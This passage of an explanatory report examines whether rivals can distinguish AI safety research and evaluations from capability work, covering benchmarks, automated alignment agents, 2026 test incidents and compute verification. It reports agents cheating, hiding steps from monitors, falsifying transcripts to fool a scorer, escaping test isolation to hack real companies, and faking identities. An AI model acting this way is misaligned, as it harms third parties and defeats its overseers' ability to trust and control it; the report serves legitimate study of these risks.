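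Cyberweapons are also hazardous for their owners because they can be stolen. Criminals who steal a cyberweapon's code have the weapon itself, without the manufacturing that a stolen missile design would require. Criminal groups have already stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the American government.

How a state handles the software flaws it finds is better evidence of its intentions than the AI it uses to find them. If it reports the flaws to software makers, it gives up much of the chance to exploit them, and outsiders can see the repairs, though not how many other flaws the state has kept for itself.

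## Whether alignment research can be told apart from capability research

An outsider can judge a piece of alignment research by its stated purpose, its method, or its measured effect on what AI systems can do. The stated purpose is the easiest to observe and the least reliable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term to mean misrepresenting capability gains as safety progress, and describes how this can happen without anyone lying. People tend to accept a paper as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, even when the same paper under other names would look like ordinary capability research. Companies want to appear responsible, and academics have reason to describe their projects in terms that funders of safety research like. A rival that relied on such labels could easily be wrong, and a developer that knew this could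 use them to disguise capability work.

The method is harder to disguise, but the same method can often serve both purposes.

### Human feedback, a safety technique that made models more useful

The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the original model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the usual aim as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want, so learning it from their choices is a natural approach to alignment.

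Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment technique, also makes a better product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that developers were using RLHF for tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy their preferences can amount to making it more intelligent. Search engines, advertisers and translation services also learn from their users' feedback, without calling it safety work.

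It is less clear how much new ability RLHF creates. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, did better than many chat models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation whose grading is meant to match human preferences. That suggests the strength of the underlying model mattered more than the later training, although chat training includes steps other than RLHF. Where the ability came from may not matter much to a rival, because a model that writes working code reliably only after RLHF has still become more capable in practice.

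An observer who knows only that a developer uses RLHF knows little about whether the work improves safety or capability. Raters can make a model safer by rewarding refusals to help build a bomb, or better at programming by rewarding correct code. Both kinds of training can use the same software and staff, and differ in the instructions to the raters and the answers they choose. In constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF, an AI gives the feedback by following written principles. An inspector could read those principles, but the developer can easily change them.

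### Interpretability and adversarial robustness

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, mostly by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Their work looks different from capability research because it doesn't require training a larger model, but the knowledge it produces is harder to classify. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) calls interpretability dual-use and says there is still no accepted criterion for deciding which parts of it mainly help safety. In one of its examples, research that helps detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) may also help people construct them.

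Some interpretability tools can also change a model. In representation engineering, researchers train a classifier to recognize the pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to a property such as honesty, then insert that pattern to make the model more honest. The same technique can make it less honest. It works without retraining but requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

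Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended when someone deliberately feeds it misleading input. Ren and colleagues collected arguments on both sides of whether it counts as capability. One argument suggests that it doesn't, because a person who is more resistant to poison isn't any smarter. Another suggests that it does, because companies haven't widely deployed self-driving cars for lack of robustness. Both are plausible, but an observer can't use either to predict what a particular project will do. Measurements showed that whether robustness counts as capability depends on the kind of attack.

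### Measuring the effect on capability

The idea of judging safety research by its measured effect goes back at least to Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper. They warn about capability externalities, which are gains in general capability that result from safety work. They recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal, then measure its effect on general capability, and claim progress only if the balance between the two has improved.

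To tell how much a method adds to safety, researchers need to measure its effect on both safety and capabilities. Suppose, for example, that ordinary image-recognition models gain 1.5 points in anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike those in the training data) for each extra point of accuracy. If a new method adds 6 points of accuracy and 10 of anomaly detection, 9 of those 10 points would have come with the accuracy anyway, so the method is responsible for only one. A method that adds 5 points of anomaly detection without changing accuracy does more for safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted real models in this way and found that anomaly detection can improve without much effect on accuracy.

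They also dispute some researchers' claim that studying long-term safety problems requires advancing capability. They argue that many safety problems can be studied without doing so, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build more capable models. Waiting works for a university group but less well for a leading developer, which has nobody ahead of it.

#### From many test scores to one capability score

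Ren and colleagues applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models. They started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

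They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its total under those weights. For the 26 chat models, this combination captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the table. Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a very small model, scored −7.56, while Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86 and Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58.

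Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two sets of scores with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 80 percent. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

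For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 percent as low. These were some of the results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
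| ANLI | Logical inference on examples chosen to fool models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with deliberately altered text | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
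| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint from harmful power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. They got similar results when they compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it. For MT-Bench, the correlation was 79.8 percent. A developer could therefore have raised many of its safety scores just by training a bigger model.

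#### Entangled and separate benchmarks

A research area's name was a poor guide to whether its benchmarks tracked general capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behavior, but ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it acts in games. More capable models did better on ETHICS and somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI. In robustness, more capable models coped better with altered text but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. The correlation with capability was slightly higher for AdvGLUE, which uses altered text, than for the ordinary language tasks it was based on (61.7 percent), so making those tasks adversarial had not made them a separate measure of safety.

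Two versions of one test can also correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ asks questions that might trigger social stereotypes. The correlation was −37.3 percent when the question left the answer unclear. It was 76.8 percent when the question included enough information to answer, because the test then mostly measures reading comprehension. The BBQ paper presented the second version as a comparison for the first, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

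Measures of calibration can mix safety and accuracy in one number. When a well-calibrated model says it is 70 percent sure, it is right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model is right. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24. An overconfident model that always claims to be certain but is right 90 percent of the time gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

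A strong negative correlation still indicates a close connection with capability, but it is more useful to a suspicious rival than a positive one. More capable models tend to know more about dangerous biology, so if a developer's model shows less of this knowledge on the biosecurity test without getting worse at everything else, the developer probably worked on removing it. A better TruthfulQA score is much weaker evidence of what the developer was doing, because those scores tend to rise with capability.

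These coefficients describe models from 2024 and earlier, and such relationships change. Ren and colleagues thought that ANLI may once have measured something separate from capability but no longer did. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides later evidence by comparing the same model before and after safety training. For ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, it reports methods that improved safety scores while largely preserving performance on three capability tests. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected a method only if it clearly lowered one of the capability scores. A method that raised capability would have passed, so the check would not catch a capability externality.

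### What the effect test cannot show

Ren and colleagues' correlations are evidence about benchmarks, but a rival usually wants to know about a particular project. A technique can improve results on an entangled benchmark without adding any capability, for example by recalibrating a model without changing its accuracy. To judge a technique, an observer needs the before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, made on the same model. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything useful. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results can't settle the dispute about it.

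The test also measures a technique's effects at only one moment. A method for reading activations might leave every capability score unchanged this year but help someone design a better model three years later.

The bigger problem is that a rival can't see all the evidence. It can run benchmarks on a model it has access to, but it can't test an internal model or a secret research program. A developer could publish its cleanest safety work and withhold the rest. Even published results get little outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers read by one person is a small sample, but independent checks are probably uncommon.

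Navaie also explains why safety claims are harder to check than capability claims. A developer can show that its model solves a problem by letting people watch. To show that the model will never do something, the developer has to rule out failures under conditions nobody has tried, including the possibility that the model behaves well only during testing. An honest developer may therefore find it easier to convince a rival that its AI is powerful than that it is under control.

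### How much leakage safety funding can tolerate

If some safety research funding ends up advancing capability, spending it may stop helping at some point. Kapelko derives such a point for a proposed scheme in which a matchmaker helps AI companies share computing power and data. The matchmaker charges a fee on each deal and spends it on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, set equal to the harm an activity does to others, which here is the added risk from reaching deployment sooner. In the race model behind the scheme, companies sometimes deploy AI even when the expected result is negative, because each fears the other will deploy first. The fund has to make AI safe enough to end that situation before the leading company reaches it.

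The calculation uses these quantities, with slightly simplified notation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ρ* | Share of the funded safety work that leaks into capability |
| *F* | Spending on safety research per year |
| *α* | How much each unit of spending speeds up safety research |
| *κ* | How much each unit of leaked spending speeds up capability |
| *μ* | Growth rate of capability without any leakage |
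| *τ* | Time spent on safety research before deployment |
| *Γ* | Distance left until the leader would deploy, on a logarithmic scale |
| *L* | Amount of safety progress still needed, which grows with the damage a catastrophe would do |

Starting from no safety progress, the fund needs a time of *L*/(*τα*(1 − *ρ*)*F*) to make AI safe enough. The leading company reaches deployment after *Γ*/(*μ* + *κρF*). The fund wins if its time is shorter, which after rearranging means that *F* × [*τΓα*(1 − *ρ*) − *Lκρ*] must be greater than *Lμ*. If the part in square brackets is zero or negative, no amount of money is enough. The leaked share therefore has to stay below

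*ρ* = *τΓα* / (*τΓα* + *Lκ*).

If *τ* = 2, *Γ* = 1.5, *L* = 3, and *α* and *κ* both equal 1, the threshold is 50 percent. Compared with a fund that leaks nothing, a fund that leaks 25 percent needs twice the budget and one that leaks 40 percent needs five times as much. At 50 percent, the fund loses no matter how much it spends. If the leader gets halfway to deployment, so that *Γ* falls to 0.75, the threshold falls to one third. The numbers are invented, but in the formula a given amount of leakage always becomes more dangerous as deployment gets closer.

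Kapelko assumes that deals never fall below some steady rate, that the fee and the efficiency of spending stay constant, and that the company in second place gets less than half of the value. The formula also assumes that safety research has always moved at its current speed, which makes the fund look more effective than it is. Under a stricter calculation that adds up safety progress as it happens, very large budgets backfire if there is any leakage, and only a limited range of budgets can work. Quadrupling an already huge budget halves the time the fund needs but cuts the leader's time to about a quarter.

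The preprint puts no measured values into the formula, and doing so would be difficult. It proposes measuring *ρ* with Ren and colleagues' correlations, but these describe how models rank on a benchmark, not what share of a grant turns into capability. The correlations can also be negative, which is impossible for a share. For *κ*, the preprint cites Ren and colleagues for the average capability spillover from interpretability research, which they did not study. Kapelko also accepts that some leakage may be impossible to remove. The formula is a useful warning that a bigger safety budget doesn't always help, but it can't yet be used to tell whether a particular program is over the limit.

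### Alignment and the risk of misuse

An alignment technique can make a rival more dangerous even if it adds nothing to capability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that someone who wants to use AGI to seize power needs an AGI that follows instructions. A badly aligned system might take control from humans, but it would be useless for carrying out a dictator's plans. Alignment research reduces the risk of an AI takeover, but many of its current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

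They think this tradeoff may be avoidable. An AGI aligned with everyone's interests would leave no group out for its operators to exploit. Misuse would also be harder if an AGI kept its original goals, since a long plan usually requires changing instructions along the way. But current techniques can train a model toward almost any goal. Anyone who can retrain a model can cheaply undo its safety training, and "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its methods make harmful systems easier to train. Harmlessness training makes misuse harder, but users keep finding jailbreaks that get around it.

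Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques. Because governments and developers can choose a model's goals, the argument is more convincing for them than for ordinary users.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes an existing use of alignment techniques for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A Western company that trains its model to refuse questions about making bombs uses much the same technique. An inspector watching the training could not tell the two apart without reading the prompts.

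Robustness is a partial exception. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct path from robustness research to a misuse catastrophe, because it makes a model's behavior more stable without determining what that behavior should be. Of the techniques considered here, resistance to jailbreaks is the closest to a purely defensive measure. It had a low correlation with capability in 2024, and it protects a state's AI from outsiders who want to use it for their own ends. It would also help a censor by making its chatbot harder for citizens to trick.

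### Automated alignment research

AI agents now do some alignment research, which removes some of the clues that help distinguish it from capability research, such as the researchers' job titles and past work. Chen and colleagues worked with the AI company Anthropic to build automated researchers from its model Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten alignment problems, other agents first surveyed the literature, and then five automated researchers worked in parallel. Each researcher proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to another copy of the model, which checked for rule-breaking. The researcher then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The researchers shared their scores and code before trying again, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

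Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, its score for the two would be the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 40 percent. If it failed to improve on just one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero. This made it harder to succeed by concentrating on a single benchmark.

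According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. On all seven problems the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. It still suggests that AI can do this kind of research cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour.

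In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. If alignment training can be that small, it may leave little for an outsider to notice.

#### The same agents on capability work

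Chen and colleagues did not assign their agents to capability research, so we can only infer what a fleet doing that work would look like. Very little in the procedure is specific to safety. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks and rewrote the instructions, the agents would still read papers, write code, train models and compare scores, and they could use the same chips. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, so other developers can adapt it.

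An inspector with access to the records would have a much easier job. The instructions state the problem the agents are working on, and the leaderboard shows what they are trying to improve. Each agent must also explain its method in writing before it sees the result, and a monitor checks that explanation against the code. Few human research groups document their work so thoroughly. Automation may therefore help inspectors with this access tell the two kinds of research apart, even though it may make the distinction harder for outsiders to see.

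The records are not completely trustworthy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs they monitored, including attempts to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. Those agents cheated to get a better score. A developer that wanted to mislead an inspector could go further and, for example, show the records of one group of agents while withholding those of another.

Some assignments would be ambiguous even with full records. Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), had Claude look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic presents this as research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors. But a developer that only wanted more capable models would also want to know how to train a model without a stronger one to supervise it. Ren and colleagues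 examined two benchmarks for scalable oversight, QuALITY and GPQA, and found that both were strongly correlated with capability.

Automation may also help capability research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks, so their agents could measure their progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and that agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor humans notice. Capability research has fewer of these difficulties, since much of it already aims to raise scores on public benchmarks. A developer that split its agents evenly between the two could still gain far more in capability than in safety.

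## Whether evaluations can be told apart from capability development

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The purpose of these dangerous-capability evaluations is to help developers decide which safeguards the model needs. But the results are useful only if evaluators get the model to perform as well as it can, which is also what capability researchers try to do.

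### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluator chooses a task that represents the danger, draws out the model's best performance on it, scores that performance, and compares the score with a threshold above which the model needs stronger protection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common test of hacking skill, the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator tells the model that a secret, the flag, is on another machine in a fictional network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. A program can score the result because the flag is either right or wrong. Anthropic began with a set of 40 such challenges in February 2025. ExploitGym, a newer and much harder set, has 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never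 been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026, and some may have no known solution.

Elicitation techniques draw out a model's best performance, and they can determine which side of a threshold it falls on. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of tasks, and a model has a 10 percent chance of solving any given task in one attempt, which puts it far below the threshold. With ten independent attempts at each task, it solves 1 − 0.9¹⁰ of them on average, or about 65 percent. The developer needs the higher figure because a determined attacker would also try more than once.

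### Where testing overlaps with capability work

Elicitation is the evaluation step hardest to distinguish from capability work. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. The prompt is useful in evaluations, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A rival that learns such a technique from a safety test can apply it to its own models the same day.

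The choice of task can also advance capability. A hard benchmark gives developers a score to try to raise, a practice Bucknall and colleagues call benchmark-chasing. If a state wants a model that can attack computers, a good test of that ability lets it measure its progress. Evaluation overlaps even more with reinforcement learning, which requires tasks, a model's attempts at them and a score for each attempt. An evaluation supplies all three, so the developer only has to adjust the model toward the attempts that scored well. OpenAI uses the same kind of sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) for some of its training and some of its evaluations. An inspector who saw only the sandboxes would have trouble telling training from evaluation.

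A test of offensive skill also requires a model that will attempt the attack, because a score of zero from a model that refuses doesn't show whether it could succeed. Anthropic therefore runs these tests without the filters and monitoring that protect its released models, and sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety training. A rival may see a capable model without safeguards as a weapon, regardless of why it lacks them.

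Only the comparison with a threshold contributes nothing to capability.

These overlaps complicate any attempt by rivals to test models together. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

- Joint work could advance the most capable systems in the world. They think this is unlikely to happen directly, because testing a model doesn't improve it, but benchmark-chasing could have this effect indirectly.
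- One side could gain on the other by learning elicitation techniques or getting a better measure of a dangerous ability.
- Testing a model's hacking skill could expose sensitive information.
- A partner with privileged access to models and testing systems could tamper with them.

They conclude that cooperation is harder on evaluations than in some other areas, but that much depends on what is evaluated and how rivals cooperate. Rivals could test whether models give false or biased answers without revealing much about national security, or share testing software while keeping their elicitation methods private. An international network of government AI safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean software in a joint trial. Simple elicitation techniques also seem to become common knowledge quickly, as the prompt "think step by step" did, so the newest and most elaborate methods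 are probably the sensitive ones.

### Tests of capability, disposition and safeguards

Evaluators can measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether the safeguards around it work. How suspicious a test looks depends partly on which of these it measures.

| Test | What the evaluator measures | Example | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best performance on a dangerous task | ExploitGym | A model with few safeguards practicing attacks |
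| Disposition | How often the model does something it shouldn't | How often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym | Much the same activity |
| Safeguards | How often a filter or monitor catches harmful behavior | OpenAI's monitor, run on records of an earlier incident | A program reading old records |

OpenAI created the disposition test in the table after its agents broke out of an evaluation in July 2026. The rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is a safety finding, but the test used the same hacking tasks as the capability test. The finding would also be useful to an intelligence agency that wanted a hacking agent to stay on its assigned target.

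Tests of safeguards are usually the easiest evaluations to tell apart from capability development. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on the July incident and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached another company. The test required no new attack, and its result does little to help build a stronger model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on evaluating control and monitoring systems without the risks of evaluating models directly. The exception among safeguard tests is the search for new jailbreaks, which can also help attackers.

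### Evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

The largest known case began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI started running the ExploitGym test on several models with reduced safeguards. The test launched tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

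The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

Both investigations found that the agents were trying to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 percent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI describes cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flags, but they acted as if the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this,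 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it reported that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents were in April. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environments, which were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models that there was no connection. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since reported a fourth incident.

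Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and it also blamed a mistake by Irregular (Reuters, 2026). Google's case came to light on September 18, and the company then confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One of the companies happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognized a real company, caused no harm and was not misaligned, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

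Britain's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, had similar trouble. It reported on August 4 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Liu and Gold (2026) explain in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Most of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst one, an agent invented several identities to persuade reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the project's maintainer refused and that investigators found no resulting harm.

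### What a foreign government could have concluded

One can only infer how a foreign government would have interpreted one of these intrusions. It might not have noticed the intrusion at all. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations its models had entered, and neither had detected the activity.

A government that did notice would have struggled to learn who was responsible. In July, Hugging Face knew only that unknown AI models had hacked it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realize their models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. If the victim had been a foreign state laboratory,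 and its government had asked Washington on July 16 whether an American company was behind the attack, OpenAI could have honestly issued a denial that would have turned out to be false within days.

The agents stole credentials and moved through the network, as spies would, but some also copied private data into a public dataset, which a spy would normally avoid. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. That might not have reassured a government, since an intelligence service preparing for a later attack would also explore a network without damaging it.

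Suppose the government starts out thinking a deliberate operation and a runaway test are equally likely. If stolen credentials are just as common in both, finding them shouldn't change that estimate, for the reason Glaser gave about arms buildups. If stolen data is copied somewhere public in one in 20 deliberate operations and half of runaway tests, finding a public copy lowers the probability of a deliberate operation from 50 to about 9 percent. These figures are invented. A government in a crisis might also act before anyone found the public copy.

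We can infer little about an attack's purpose from the fact that AI agents carried it out. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Politico article, describes hackers who had AI agents find and exploit software flaws without human help. The hackers wrote their technical documentation in Russian and attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. Google said this was probably the first fully automated cyberattack.

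Agents can also look hostile while doing ordinary work. The research nonprofit Transluce found two failed attempts by AI agents to hack government websites, one American and one Canadian. In the Canadian case, the agents were apparently searching for historical records. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that Transluce linked some of the related activity to OpenAI but could not confidently attribute all of the attempts to it.

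On October 16, three American agencies published voluntary guidance that classifies such events as "control incidents". In a control incident, a highly capable agent significantly exceeds the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from its operator or an adversary. The category would help two governments that already trusted each other's accounts, but the victim can't apply it without knowing the agent's instructions, which the operator holds.

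The best evidence of purpose in the OpenAI case was the agents' written reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records. But when Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts from those records, they found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of them while trying to fool the scorer.

Learning that the intrusion was a safety test would not have been very reassuring to a foreign government, because it would also have meant learning that a rival's company had a model able to break into a major technology firm and had failed to contain it. The British tests might have looked worse, because a state body ran them with some safeguards off and the internet connected. A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether Britain's intelligence services would see the results.

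### How visible evaluations are

Evaluations nevertheless leave more public evidence than many other kinds of safety work. The paper and code for ExploitGym are online. Anthropic publishes its models' scores on some hacking benchmarks, which rivals can compare with their own tests of the released models. Outsiders may see no evidence of an interpretability project unless its researchers publish.

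Independent evaluators can add evidence that a developer would not produce alone. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand unredacted transcripts and six days on its premises, and they took no payment. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune (2026). The British institute published an embarrassing result of its own.

The developer still controlled much of what outsiders learned. OpenAI asked the investigators to concentrate on July 7 to 13, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The Decoder reports that METR believes a full investigation, including whether particular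 training runs had caused the behavior, could take weeks or months.

Other companies disclosed less. Meta wouldn't tell NPR (2026) any more about what its model had done. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google made no public announcement until The Wall Street Journal reported its case in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that its safety checks had worked as intended. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose.

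Outside evaluators can also create the problem. Irregular's environments were involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so one firm's mistakes exposed the internet to models from three developers. Government evaluators may reassure people at home but worry other countries. Fortune (2026) reported that the U.S. Commerce Department announced agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release, and that the announcement then disappeared from the department's website. A rival state could see such an agreement as a safety measure or as early access to a cyberweapon.

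Publishing a high score on a dangerous-capability test warns the public and also advertises the model's strength. The developer's next actions are better evidence of its purpose. If it delays a release or pauses training, as OpenAI did after the July incident, it accepts a setback that a developer interested only in capability would try to avoid.

Evaluations of internal models are the hardest for outsiders to see. The public learned about one such evaluation only because it went wrong and led to the attack on Hugging Face.

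## Whether observers can see what computing power is used for

A developer can keep its research and evaluations private, but both run on AI chips, which fill buildings and draw power. Suppose a developer tells a rival that it has reserved 20,000 chips for safety work for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the reservation comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Those chips could therefore train a model of that size three times, and the rival will want to know whether the developer is using them for that instead.

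The rival can look for evidence at four levels, each of which requires closer access than the one before.

| Level | What an observer can learn | Main means | Does it separate safety use from capability use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Rough size of a site, and whether it is running | Satellites, heat images, power meters | No |
| Chips | Number, type and hours available | Registers, inspections, cameras | No |
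| Type of workload | Training, inference or something unrelated to AI | Power probes, chip readings, limits on data links | No, though it can help rule out a very large training run |
| Content of the job | Code, data, instructions and results | Re-running jobs, reading code | Often, but some jobs serve both purposes |

### Buildings and power

Satellite images can show data centers and power plants under construction. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that such images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI. Analysts may even struggle to tell a data center from other industrial buildings, and cooling equipment is perhaps the best clue. Scher and Thiergart think a search for hidden sites could work if the sites that matter have more than about 50,000 chips. A site with 20,000 would be easier to miss.

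Power use gives a rough limit on how many chips are running. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw a kilowatt, 20,000 chips need 20 megawatts, whatever they are used for. Inspectors can use power only to confirm that the chips are doing nothing. An operator can unplug the site, and inspectors can check that it has no other source of electricity, but this also stops all useful work there.

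### Chips and chip-hours

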